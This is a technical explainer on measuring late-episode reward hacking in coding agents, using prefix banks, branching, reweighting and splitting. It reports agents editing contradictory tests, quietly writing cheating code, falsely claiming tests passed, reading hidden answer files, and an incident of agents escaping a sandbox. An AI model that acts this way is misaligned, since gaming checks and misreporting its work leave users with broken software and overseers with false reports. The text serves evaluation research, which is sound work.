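# Testing for late-episode reward hacking with prefilled histories and mid-episode branching

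## Why test an agent from the middle of an episode

Late-episode reward hacking is cheating that starts partway through a long task. A language-model agent works in a loop, in which the model issues a command, reads the output and issues the next command. It may work honestly for dozens of these steps before it tries to defeat the check that scores it. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator can start the agent on a task and wait. The evaluator can also start the agent late in the task, with a history of earlier work already in its context, and sample many times what it does next. This takes far less compute, but it is harder to say whether it gives the same answer, partly because the agent may not have produced that history itself.

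### A coding agent with an impossible test

An agent has to fix the way astropy, a Python library for astronomy, writes formatted table columns. An evaluator has altered the test so that it compares the same output with two different expected texts. No honest fix can match both, so any submission that passes is a cheat. The task follows the method in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). The agent can read and edit the test file, although its instructions include the line "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". It may submit up to ten times, and after each rejection it sees which tests failed. The agent should report the contradiction.

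The agent typically starts by reading the bug report, changing the table-writing code and submitting. The test fails, so it studies the error output, tries another fix and fails again. After more rejections, it may work out that the two expected texts differ and that no fix can satisfy the test. It can then say so, keep submitting honest fixes until the limit, or open the test file. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on this task, and it cheated in 97% of episodes. In one of them, the agent wrote "I think the test has a typo" and decided that a value of 0003 should have read 0001. After 23 failures on a different programming problem, another open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat".

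### Terms

An *episode* is an agent's complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final submission. *Gaming*, or reward hacking, means satisfying the check that scores a task while defeating the task's evident purpose. Editing the astropy test is gaming, and so is writing table code that detects the test and returns the expected result, even though the test file is unchanged. An agent that makes ten honest attempts and has them all rejected has only failed, not gamed the task.

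*Gaming propensity* is the probability that a model games the task from a given state, over a stated number of further steps. To use invented figures, the astropy agent might have a propensity of 1% over its first twenty steps and 30% over the twenty steps after its eighth rejection. A single cheating rate for the model would hide this difference, which is an example of *within-episode drift*, a change in gaming propensity between the early and late steps of one episode. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the episode, and only the context and the files change.

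A *full run* is an episode that the tested model carries out from the first step. A late-state test begins from a *prefix*. The prefix is everything in the model's context at the starting point, together with the matching state of its environment. For the astropy agent after eight rejections, the prefix contains the instructions, the eight fixes with the agent's comments, the eight error reports, and the repository as those fixes left it. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the text alone and rebuilds the files separately. The wider sense is more useful for testing, because if the context describes edits that the files do not contain, the agent is in a state no real episode would reach.

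*Prefill* is text placed in the model's context as if the model had written it. For example, an evaluator might add the comment "this test is wrong, I will correct it" to the agent's own turn. *Branching* means sampling several independent continuations from the same prefix. For example, the evaluator might restore the episode to the moment after the eighth rejection, sample a hundred continuations, and count those in which the agent edits the test within twenty steps. A *prefix bank* is a fixed collection of late states to branch from.

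A prefix is *on-policy* if the tested model produced it itself under the same conditions. It is *off-policy* if another model, an older version of the tested model or a person wrote or edited it. Evaluators may barely notice when a prefix becomes off-policy. Tian and colleagues let a larger model correct a small model's wrong steps so that its runs could continue, so the histories contained steps from both models. After they trained the small model further, even its own steps were off-policy, because an older version had written them.

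### What is wrong with waiting

Full runs work well enough on the astropy task, because nearly every one ends in a cheat, but they work badly where gaming is rare or the task is long. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 20 large software projects, such as porting Kubernetes to another programming language, with time limits of two to ten hours. The average run used 27.2 million tokens (word fragments). Single runs could cost hundreds of dollars, and a full sweep cost tens of thousands. The agent took at least one step that looked like an exploit in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checks in one of 200 runs (0.5%), and one case is not enough to study the circumstances of gaming.

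Reward hacking also tends to come late in an episode, so an evaluator who starts from the beginning has to run many earlier steps first. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) annotated 314 runs that contained reward hacking and found that the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%. They selected these runs from more than 31,000 public ones and included some exploits that people had deliberately elicited, so the figures may not hold for ordinary use. They are still consistent with an agent working legitimately for a good while before it tries to hack.

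A purely illustrative calculation gives the scale. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and 5% of episodes reach the state of interest, say an eighth rejection with the contradiction already noticed. To observe 100 visits to that state, an evaluator needs about 2,000 full runs:

- full runs: 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 runs, and 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 steps
- branching: 100 continuations × 20 steps = 2,000 steps

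The two-hundredfold saving is somewhat overstated. Late steps use more tokens than early ones because the agent's software sends the accumulated context to the model again at every call. In *SWE-Marathon*, the models' own output made up only about 0.5% of all tokens. If the context grows steadily and the continuations cover steps 181 to 200, the saving in tokens read is nearer a hundredfold. Finding the first prefix to record also takes 20 full runs on average at a 5% rate, or 4,000 steps, which is twice as many as all the continuations take. And a hundred continuations from one prefix all test the same history, whereas 2,000 full runs would supply a hundred different ones.

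Even with unlimited money, full runs would be hard to interpret. Two astropy episodes that both reach an eighth rejection will differ in the code the agent has written, the error messages it has seen and how much context it carries, and in one of them the agent may already have called the test a typo. If gaming is more common in runs with more failures, any of these differences could be the cause. Also, an agent that edits the test after its third rejection never reaches an eighth, so the runs that do may be the ones in which the model leaned towards honesty from the start. Desai and colleagues add that random sampling, scheduling and accumulated tool output can all make multi-hour runs of the same configuration diverge. Branching lets the evaluator change one item in the history and keep the rest fixed.

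### Kinds of late state, and where they come from

Evaluators have mostly looked at three sorts of late state: accumulated failures, a prior hack, and pressure from instructions or deadlines.

The astropy case is an example of accumulated failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expect pressure-driven misbehaviour to be most likely late in long runs on tasks the agent keeps failing. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on a very hard cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They are extrapolating from three models of modest size, and one of their own results doesn't fit. In a business task where the evaluator kept rejecting the agent's work and the agent could access a competitor's finished version, most of the Gemma-4-31B runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection.

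In the prior-hack state, the context already contains a cheat that worked. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in one continuous context, with the answer in a hidden file. Each game is an episode in the sense used above, so this is carry-over between episodes. Models often needed several games before they first opened the file, but once they had opened it, they almost always did so again. This result is hard to interpret because a model that has found the file knows where the answers are, and because a run with one hack in it may simply come from a hack-prone model.

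In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a programming problem with a faulty test. Some agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and the others saw an empty record. All of them then moved on, in the same conversation, to a new problem with an empty record. On the new problem, 70% of the agents who had seen the cheat broke the rule, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights never changed, so most of the effect must have come from the conversation itself, which a prefix preserves. However, the cheat was a teammate's, and an agent's own earlier hack might have a different effect.

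Instructions or deadlines can also put pressure on an agent. For the astropy agent, this could be a message after the eighth rejection saying that the release goes out in an hour. There is less evidence about this kind of pressure. Roth and colleagues told models that winning would bring a reward, or that their existence depended on winning, and the hack rate barely changed. The Claude and Gemini models they tested hacked less under the heavier threats. But these prompts came at the start of a single game, so the results don't show how the same words would affect an agent that has already failed eight times.

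An evaluator can take any of these states from a record or invent it. A recorded state comes from the log of an actual run by the tested model or another model. It keeps the false starts and half-finished files that a person would not think to write, but it also reflects how that run was selected for the log. An invented state lets the evaluator change one detail at a time. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed their models the output of a failing test, followed by a line stating how many times the fix had failed so far, and varied that number from 1 to 20 with everything else unchanged. (They were reading the models' internal activations at that point, and did not count cheats.) No collection of full runs offers such a clean comparison, but the invented context is less plausible because it mentions twenty failures and shows only one. An evaluator can also combine the two approaches, for example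 by rewriting only the last turn of a recorded astropy episode.

### What a developer wants to know

A developer might train a model against gaming in short episodes until it reports contradictory tests on the first or second attempt and its cheating rate on the short benchmark is close to zero. That benchmark doesn't measure whether the model would behave the same way after eight or forty rejections.

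Training that starts every attempt at step one rarely reaches late states, for the same reason that full-run tests rarely do, so it has little chance to correct what happens there. Tian and colleagues make this argument about command-line agents, and their measurements give it some support. They took steps at which a small model had gone wrong, restarted from just before each one, and sampled 16 continuations per prefix. The untrained model made false claims about tests, such as reporting a pass without running them, in 26.7% of continuations. A version rewarded only for the final test result did better on whole tasks but still made such claims in 22.5%. Training that started from these late points and penalised the specific error reduced the rate to 8.1%. Making false claims about tests is related to reward hacking but not quite the same, and the judge used for these measurements was also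 used in training, although another judge model found a similar pattern. Still, a developer who looked only at task scores would have missed that the error persisted.

A clean result on short tasks is also a poor guarantee for long ones. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between how well an agent's code does on tests the agent can see and on tests it cannot. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution is under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for tasks above 25,000 lines. The paper attributes this to large programs having more interacting parts. Because the comparison is between small and large tasks, it does not establish drift within an episode. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a training method against gaming and leaves multi-turn tasks to future work, but suggests that exploitation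 may be more pronounced there.

A late-state test would let this developer check each new version of the model in an afternoon, provided the result is valid. The gaming propensity measured from a prefix may not match what the same model does when it reaches that point in a full run. Using a history the model didn't write may also affect the result, since Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models can tell inserted text from their own.

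## What a branched test estimates

Developers run branched tests to estimate the late gaming rate of full runs. In a 200-step task, for example, this could be the share of runs reaching step 180 in which the agent games the task during the last 20 steps. A branched test starts at step 180 from stored prefixes and measures how often the agent games the task over the same 20 steps. The two rates can differ severalfold, no matter how many continuations the evaluator samples.

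### State weights and behaviour within a state

Suppose a run at step 180 is in one of three states: repeated failure, prior hack, or calm (little has gone wrong). The figures in the table are invented, and the rest of the section uses them.

| State at step 180 | Share of full runs | Gaming propensity, last 20 steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Repeated failure | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
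| Prior hack | 5% | 60% | 3.0 points |
| All runs | 100% | | 6.9% |

Each contribution is the state's share multiplied by the propensity there, and the late gaming rate is their sum:

late gaming rate = Σ d(s) × g(s)

The *state weight*, d(s), is the share of full runs that are in state s at step 180. The gaming propensity from that state is g(s). Only one run in twenty reaches the prior-hack state, but that state accounts for 3.0 of the 6.9 points.

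A branched test replaces d(s) with b(s), the share of the prefix bank that the evaluator has given to state s. Evaluators tend to over-represent rare states because those are the states they want to study. A bank split equally among the three states gives an estimate of (2 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 24%, more than three times the true rate, even if every prefix is genuine.

An evaluator who knows the true shares can correct this by weighting each continuation by its history's true share divided by one third, which is 2.1 for calm histories, 0.75 for repeated failures and 0.15 for prior hacks. The result is 6.9% again. The true shares usually come from a sample of full runs, so full runs are still needed, but branching makes the estimate from them more precise. If the evaluator counts gaming in 500 full runs, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. If the same 500 runs are used only to estimate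 the three shares, and heavy branching measures the three propensities precisely, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, which would otherwise take 2,000 full runs.

Reweighting corrects the share of each state, but it cannot correct for a prefix that changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the evaluator wrote the prior-hack prefixes by hand, and the model games the task from them 20% of the time instead of 60%. The reweighted figure is then 1.4 + 2.5 + 1.0 = 4.9%, which is wrong because it uses the wrong propensity for the prior-hack state.

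An artificial prefix can change behaviour because its text differs from that of a real history. A model with fixed weights responds only to its context and environment, so a handwritten history that matched a real one word for word would produce the same propensity to hack. A prefix labelled "prior hack" stands in for all the histories in which the model really cheated, but it may be shorter, blunter or in a different style from any of them.

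Writing g̃(s) for the propensity from the bank's prefixes, the total error of an unweighted test splits into two parts:

test result − true rate = Σ (b(s) − d(s)) × g(s) + Σ b(s) × (g̃(s) − g(s))

With equal thirds and the handwritten prefixes, the test gives 10.7%. The wrong shares add 17.1 points and the wrong behaviour subtracts 13.3, so the poorer prefixes bring the result closer to the truth. If the handwritten prefixes had yielded 8.7%, the test would have matched the full-run rate exactly, even though both the shares and the behaviour were badly wrong. An overall match between a branched test and full runs is therefore weak evidence that the test works, while a state-by-state comparison is much harder to pass by accident.

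### When the model changes, so do the states

Suppose the developer now trains the agent to cheat less during the first 180 steps, and the training doesn't change how it behaves from any given late state. The share of prior-hack states falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of calm states rises from 70% to 74%. The late gaming rate of full runs falls by a third, from 6.9% to about 4.6% (1.48% + 2.5% + 0.6%). The fixed bank gives 24% before and after the training, and reweighting with the old shares gives 6.9% both times, so a developer who relied on this test would discard a countermeasure that worked.

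The bank can also overstate an improvement. Suppose a different countermeasure halves the propensity to hack after a prior hack, from 60% to 30%, and leaves the shares unchanged. The hacking rate in full runs falls from 6.9% to 5.4%, or by about a fifth, while the rate on the equal-thirds bank falls from 24% to 14%, or by more than 40%.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, has a general theory of this mismatch. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write the total cost of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a sum over time steps. Each term averages the cost of the policy's action over the states that the policy itself brings about. This is the same decomposition as above, and both factors depend on the policy. Retraining can change both how the policy acts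 in a given state and which states it reaches, but a test on a fixed bank measures only the change in how it acts.

The conventional method trains and checks the copy on states that the expert visited. If the copy errs on those states with probability ε per step, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over T steps on its own, a result that Ross and colleagues take from Ross and Bagnell. Once the car drifts towards the verge, it encounters views of the road that the expert's driving never included, and the low error rate no longer applies. The bound grows with T² because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and can then go wrong on up to T steps.

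With ε at 0.1% and T at 200, the error rate on the expert's states would give 0.2 mistakes per episode, while the bound allows 40. Some cases come near the bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts a sequence item by item. The program errs 0.1% of the time when it is always given the correct previous item, but when it has to use its own previous answer, their formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps.

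An evaluator who uses only clean histories from a well-behaved agent is like someone who checks the copy only on the expert's states. The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how large the gap will be for a coding agent. If the evaluator measures ε on the policy's own states instead, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

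DAgger's remedy is to run the current policy, have the expert supply the right action for each state it visits, add these state-action pairs to the training data, retrain and repeat. For a branched test, the equivalent is to collect new prefixes from the current model's runs after each substantial change to the model. DAgger keeps old states in its training data, which does no harm in training. But an evaluator who keeps old prefixes also has to re-estimate how often the current model would reach those states.

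### Hacking again after a hack

The 60% in the prior-hack row describes runs that already contained a hack. It does not measure the hack's effect, because full runs can produce such a figure even when the hack has no effect.

Suppose an agent plays several games in a row in each run. In 20% of runs, it has a 90% chance of cheating in each game, and in the other 80% of runs, it has a 5% chance. Within a run, the games are independent, so cheating in one doesn't affect the next.

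- cheating in any one game: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%
- cheating in two given games: 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 16.4%
- cheating in the second game after cheating in the first: 16.4 / 22 = about 75%

After an honest first game, the hacking rate in the second is about 7%. The rate is much higher after a hacked first game, possibly because the runs that hack the first game were already prone to hacking. An evaluator would have to rule out this explanation before calling hacking "addictive", the word Roth and colleagues use.

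Economists have the same difficulty with unemployment, since people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event happens. If people have urns with different mixtures, a past red draw predicts a future one even though no draw affects the next. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence. In true state dependence, everyone starts with identical urns, and each red draw adds more red balls. In a third case, the urns' contents change at random between draws, whatever the outcome, so past draws still help predict future ones, but older draws help less. A long agent episode could easily resemble this third case, because the context keeps changing whether or not the agent cheats.

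Heckman had to separate these explanations by following the same people over many years and modelling their unobserved differences. An evaluator can separate them more easily. When the weights are fixed, any difference in how prone two runs are to hacking must come from the task, the context or the environment, and the evaluator can copy all three and restart from the copy.

The evaluator takes a prefix in which the agent cheated in the first game and makes a second version, replacing the cheat with an honest solution that has the same score. The evaluator also has to change the files to match, then samples continuations from both versions and subtracts one gaming rate from the other. In the invented population, the gaming rate from either version would be 90% for a hack-prone run and 5% for any other run, so the difference would be zero for both kinds of run. If the cheat itself affects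 later gaming, the two rates will differ. Vaid's experiment with the teammate's cheat follows the same logic, since the experimenter decided which record an agent saw.

The choice of prefixes affects what the comparison measures. About 82% of the runs with a cheat in the first game are hack-prone, so deleting those cheats mainly shows the effect of a hack in hack-prone runs. Inserting cheats into honest runs measures the effect in a different population, where it may differ, if only because a rate of 90% has little room to rise. Editing only one version also introduces a passage the model didn't write, and that passage could cause the difference instead of the missing hack. The evaluator can reduce this problem by rewriting the same turn in both versions, once with the cheat and once without.

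It also helps to analyse the results in pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the standard error from the per-question differences when two models answer the same questions. The same arithmetic applies to two versions of the same prefix. If the two versions' gaming rates have equal variance across prefixes and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the part of the variance that comes from differences between prefixes.

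### How much a prefix bank is worth

Fifty continuations from one prefix share a history, so they carry less information than fifty continuations from fifty prefixes. How much less depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prefixes. When ρ is 0, all prefixes have the same gaming rate, and another continuation from the same prefix is as informative as one from a new prefix. When ρ is 1, all continuations from a given prefix end the same way, so running more than one adds no information.

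*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys that interview people in groups. With m continuations per prefix, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 prefixes with 50 continuations each and ρ = 0.3:

- design effect: 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7
- effective sample size: 1,000 / 15.7 = about 64

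If the test finds a gaming rate of 24%, the 95% margin is ±2.6 points when the thousand samples are treated as independent, but ±10.5 points at the effective sample size of 64. Adding more continuations barely narrows the margin, because each prefix contributes at most 1/ρ effective samples (here 3.3), where ρ is the correlation between continuations of the same prefix. Even with unlimited continuations, the 20 prefixes would be equivalent to about 67 independent samples.

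The same ceiling applies if the evaluator repeatedly asks a language model whether the same continuation counts as gaming. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

It is uncertain whether a correlation of 0.3 is realistic for late-state tests. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tool use, 64 times. They found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and difficulty. Their figures are for correct answers to different questions, whereas a late-state test measures gaming from different prefixes. In the running example, the three propensities alone imply a correlation of 0.36 in the equal-thirds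 bank, so 0.3 isn't implausibly high. An evaluator who reports each state separately needs the correlation among prefixes of the same state, which may be lower.

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of continuations, using more items with fewer attempts at each is always better. A thousand continuations from 200 prefixes, five from each, would be worth about 455 independent samples instead of 64. But their calculation leaves out the compute needed to get a new item, which is substantial for a late prefix. In the earlier illustration, finding one took about 4,000 steps of full runs, while a continuation took 20. With those step counts and ρ at 0.3, the most efficient design takes about 22 continuations from each prefix.

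Ignoring the grouping is a common way to overstate precision. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three benchmarks with related questions. On one, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to get steadier results. This can change the rate the test is supposed to measure. If gaming in the running example depended on a single word choice, a temperature of zero would change the 2% and 10% rates to 0% and the 60% rate to 100%, and the weighted rate would be 5% instead of 6.9%.

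Grouping matters most when a test finds no gaming at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 independent clean trials before the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate falls below 5%. A thousand clean continuations look like more than enough. If they come from 20 prefixes and are worth roughly 64 trials, a model that games 1% of the time would still pass about half the time. (This is approximate, since the correlation at such a low rate could differ from 0.3.)

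### Prefixes the model would rarely write

Reweighting by state requires the evaluator to sort prefixes into kinds and to know how common each kind is. *Importance weighting* applies the same correction to each prefix individually. Each continuation is weighted by p/q, where p is the probability that the tested model would produce the prefix and q is the probability that the bank's source produces it. For example, a prefix that the source produces once in a hundred attempts and the model once in ten thousand has a weight of 0.01. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the gaming rate in ordinary runs if the source can produce every prefix from which the model might go on to game.

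For text, a prefix's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences in style compound. If the tested model assigns each token a probability 10% lower than the source does, a 200-token prefix has a weight of 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. Even if the model games the task every time from such a prefix, the result adds almost nothing to the estimate. A prefix that contains a test report the real environment could never return has a weight of exactly zero.

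EleutherAI, a research group, tried the method on reward hacking. It trained GPT-OSS-20B on cheating solutions to programming problems, saved the model at several points during training, and prefilled its reasoning with the opening words of reasoning about an exploit. The best prefills came from a sibling model, through a method called reasoning interpolation. EleutherAI then compared the weighted estimates with how often the model cheated without a prefill. At the first saved point, the real rate was about 0.03% and the estimate was a hundred thousand times lower. The next two estimates were too low by factors of roughly 600 and 90,000. Later in training, the estimates came within a small factor of the real rates, but one of them was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability.

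The early failures fairly clearly happened because the prefills all pointed towards deliberate cheating, which was seldom how the model came to cheat. In 35 of the 56 real exploits at the third saved point, the reasoning contained no exploit-related words. The model had reasoned innocently and still written cheating code. The estimate therefore left out most of the cheating.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most tests. Suppose 10% of a model's gaming follows an announcement that it will cheat, and the other 90% happens quietly. The bank produces 500 cases of gaming, but its source writes quiet histories only once in a thousand. In about six out of ten such tests, no quiet case turns up, and the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. In a test with one quiet case, that case gets so much weight that the estimate is nearly double the true rate. The average over many tests is correct,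 but an evaluator usually runs only one. If that test has no quiet case, the weights look even, and nothing in the data shows that the estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analyse the general form of this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The variance of the estimate has two parts. One shrinks as the event becomes more common in the samples, and the other grows as the importance weights of the samples showing the event become more unequal. Making the source much more likely to produce the event reduces the first part but can greatly increase the second. They therefore adjust the tested model's parameters to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and use the adjusted model as the source. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average over 800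 times as efficient as plain sampling.

The events in that comparison were defined by which tokens appear in the output, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events on the smaller model, the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is useful for distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion, but far too coarse to distinguish 6.9% from 4.9%.

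### Splitting runs on the way to a late event

*Multilevel splitting* avoids foreign prefixes. Physicists used it to simulate particles passing through a barrier. In the version Kahn and Harris described in 1951, a particle that reaches a more important region becomes two, each with half the weight, and both continue independently. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) analyses the general method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities.

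Suppose the astropy agent reaches a fourth rejection without cheating in 40% of runs, and 25% of those runs reach an eighth. Suppose also that the agent notices the contradiction in half of the runs that reach an eighth rejection, and edits the test in 10% of the runs where it notices. The probability that a run includes the whole sequence is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5%. A test of 200 full runs would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none.

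With splitting, the evaluator starts 200 runs and continues each one until it reaches the fourth rejection or ends. About 80 reach the fourth rejection, and the evaluator saves their states. It then starts 200 continuations from those states and saves the states of the 50 or so that reach the eighth rejection. Two more rounds of 200 follow, and about 20 runs in the last round edit the test. Multiplying the four observed fractions gives an estimate of 0.5%. If each stage takes 50 steps, the total is 40,000 steps, the same as for 200 full runs. The standard error is at best about 27% of the estimate, compared with 100% for full runs. In practice it will be higher, because the saved states differ and many of the later ones descend from the same early run.

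The model writes every prefix in this procedure, so no artificial history distorts its behaviour. The first three fractions also give the evaluator the state weights, because they measure how often the model reaches those states.

Glasserman and colleagues show that with too many copies, the amount of computation grows very rapidly, while with too few, the method loses its advantage over plain simulation. The best number of copies keeps the expected number of live runs roughly constant from stage to stage, as in the astropy calculation.

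The stages are harder to choose. The calculation omits runs in which the agent edits the test without first noticing the contradiction, or cheats before its fourth rejection, as most of the cheating Gemma-4-31B runs do. Ideally, the stages would follow a score that rises as gaming becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score is the probability that the event will eventually happen, given everything so far. For a late-state test, that probability is the gaming propensity, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. A rough substitute such as the number of rejections can still work, though a poor one wastes effort on runs that aren't heading towards the event.

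*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a form of splitting to language models, but in a much simpler setting. It estimates how often a given token would be the top prediction of a language model with one to four layers, and it splits in the space of the model's internal activations. This requires a statistical model of which activations are typical, and any error in that statistical model carries over into the estimate.

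The main practical requirement for an agent is that it can be resumed from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the same requirement for simulators in general. For a coding agent, the state to restore includes any processes its commands have left running, as well as the files and the context.

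## Rebuilding a late state and sampling from it

To restart the astropy agent after its eighth rejection, an evaluator goes through five steps:

1. Choose the branch point, in this case the moment when the eighth error report arrives.
2. Restore the repository and any running processes to their condition at that moment.
3. Restore the context, in the form in which the model read it.
4. Sample continuations, each in its own copy of the environment, for a fixed number of steps.
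5. Score what the agent did after the branch point.

### Choosing the branch point

The simplest rule is to branch every run at the same step, say step 180. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how often full runs game the task late in the episode, but it mixes different situations, since one astropy run may have had two rejections by step 180 and another nine. Branching after a fixed number of rejections gives more comparable states, though the result then applies only to runs that reach that number.

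An evaluator who wants to see a lot of gaming can branch just before a known hack. The gaming rate from such prefixes overestimates the rate in ordinary runs, but it is well below the 100% of the runs the prefixes came from. In the invented three-state example, 6.9% of runs game the task after step 180. If the evaluator branches at step 180 from only those runs, about 30% of the new continuations will game the task. The rate is lower because many of the original runs gamed the task by chance, from a state where most continuations stay honest.

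Tian and colleagues branched just before known errors, and their data show the same drop. The untrained model repeated its false claims about tests in only 26.7% of new samples. Part of the drop may come from the judging, because one model flagged the original errors and a different one judged the new samples.

### Restoring files and processes

An evaluator can store a snapshot during the original run, rerun the recorded commands later, or have another model simulate the environment.

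A complete snapshot is the most faithful of the three. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, treats files and process memory as two parts of one state. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two frameworks for coding agents, reset the repository with Git, which undoes file edits but doesn't affect running processes. If the astropy agent had a Python session open, that session would still hold the table code it loaded before the reset. Common snapshot tools also tend to save only one of the two parts. In the *DeltaBox* comparison, a Btrfs or LVM snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds and saves files but not processes. A snapshot of a Firecracker virtual machine takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and saves processes but not files.

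Saved files are enough to rebuild a late state if the agent works under certain restrictions. In the system that *TenonAgent* (2026) describes, every command must run as a fresh process and finish completely, and everything that later commands need must be in designated folders. No later command may depend on a background server, an open network connection or a live shell session. If a task breaks these rules, the system keeps the original sandbox running instead of rebuilding it.

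A snapshot of the sandbox does not save the state of anything outside it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes checkpoints that save an agent's processes and messages but leave external services in their current state. If the agent has already uploaded a package or sent an email, restoring a checkpoint does not undo that, and a hundred continuations might each send the email again.

Rerunning the commands needs only a log, so it also works for runs without snapshots. The replayed steps use no model tokens, but slow commands take their full time again, and any command that depends on the clock, randomness or the network may give a different result.

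A language model can simulate tool responses without a real environment. It reads the history and the agent's command and writes what the command might have returned, as OpenAI's tool simulators do. This may be the only option when the original files are gone. But the simulator has to predict what the agent's code would do, and it can be wrong. It might report that an honest astropy fix passes the contradictory test, which is impossible, leaving the agent no reason to cheat. Or it might report that the test still fails after the agent has edited it, and the agent might give up on a hack that would have worked.

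### MiRL: keeping only the prefixes that rerun exactly

In October 2026, Tian and colleagues published MiRL, a method for training command-line agents from late states that it rebuilds by rerunning commands. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on each of 2,017 tasks. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, flagged only steps likely to lead to failure, corrected them, and checked its own corrections in the same way. They discarded a run if three corrections in a row failed.

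This gave 12,746 error steps. Claude Opus 5 sorted them into types, and the eight most frequent types accounted for 52.1% of the steps. The most frequent type, false claims about tests, covers only cases where the agent runs a check that never exercises the behaviour it is supposed to test. Claiming success with no check at all is a separate type.

Tian and colleagues then sampled 80 prefixes for each of the eight types, 640 in total. They had saved only the text, because storing the container (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) at every step would have taken too much space. So they reran each prefix's commands in a fresh container and kept the prefix only if every command returned exactly the recorded output, which left 219 prefixes (34%).

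They acknowledge that this filter may bias the training data, because it removes tasks whose outputs vary. In a late-state test, it would also remove long histories more often than short ones. If each command has a 98% chance of reproducing its output, a prefix with 10 commands passes the filter 82% of the time, and one with 100 commands only 13%. At that rate, the filter would discard most of the late states the evaluator wanted to study.

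The filter may also exclude some kinds of behaviour. Tian and colleagues measured only the four error types that had enough prefixes left after filtering. One type they left out was killing processes without checking what they were, although it was more than three times as common as one of the types they measured. This is probably because process IDs change from run to run, so any command that lists them fails the comparison.

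For the astropy task, requiring an exact match would be far too strict. Pytest, the usual Python test runner, prints how many seconds the tests took, so almost any prefix in which the agent ran the tests would fail. An evaluator could mask times and process IDs before comparing. An exact match can also be too lenient, because a command that writes random data to a file without printing anything always passes.

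In training, the model continued each surviving prefix 16 times. A continuation earned a reward only if the final tests passed and a judge model found that the agent had avoided the error in its next five steps. The gains did carry over to complete runs, as far as task scores show:

- On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, MiRL scored 51.8%. TMax-4B, which has the same base model but trained on whole tasks, scored 47.4%, and MiRL used about a third as many training runs.
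- On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two were about equal, at 21.3% and 20.6%.

When Tian and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, starting from late prefixes raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by 7.9 points, and the reward for avoiding the error raised it by another 6.5. They trained each method only once and used the same benchmark to help choose which saved version of each model to report.

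On new prefixes, the measured errors fell by 43% to 57% on average across two judges, but Tian and colleagues did not measure whether they also became rarer in complete runs from the first step. The reduction there could be larger or smaller, because the trained model may reach error-prone states more or less often than before.

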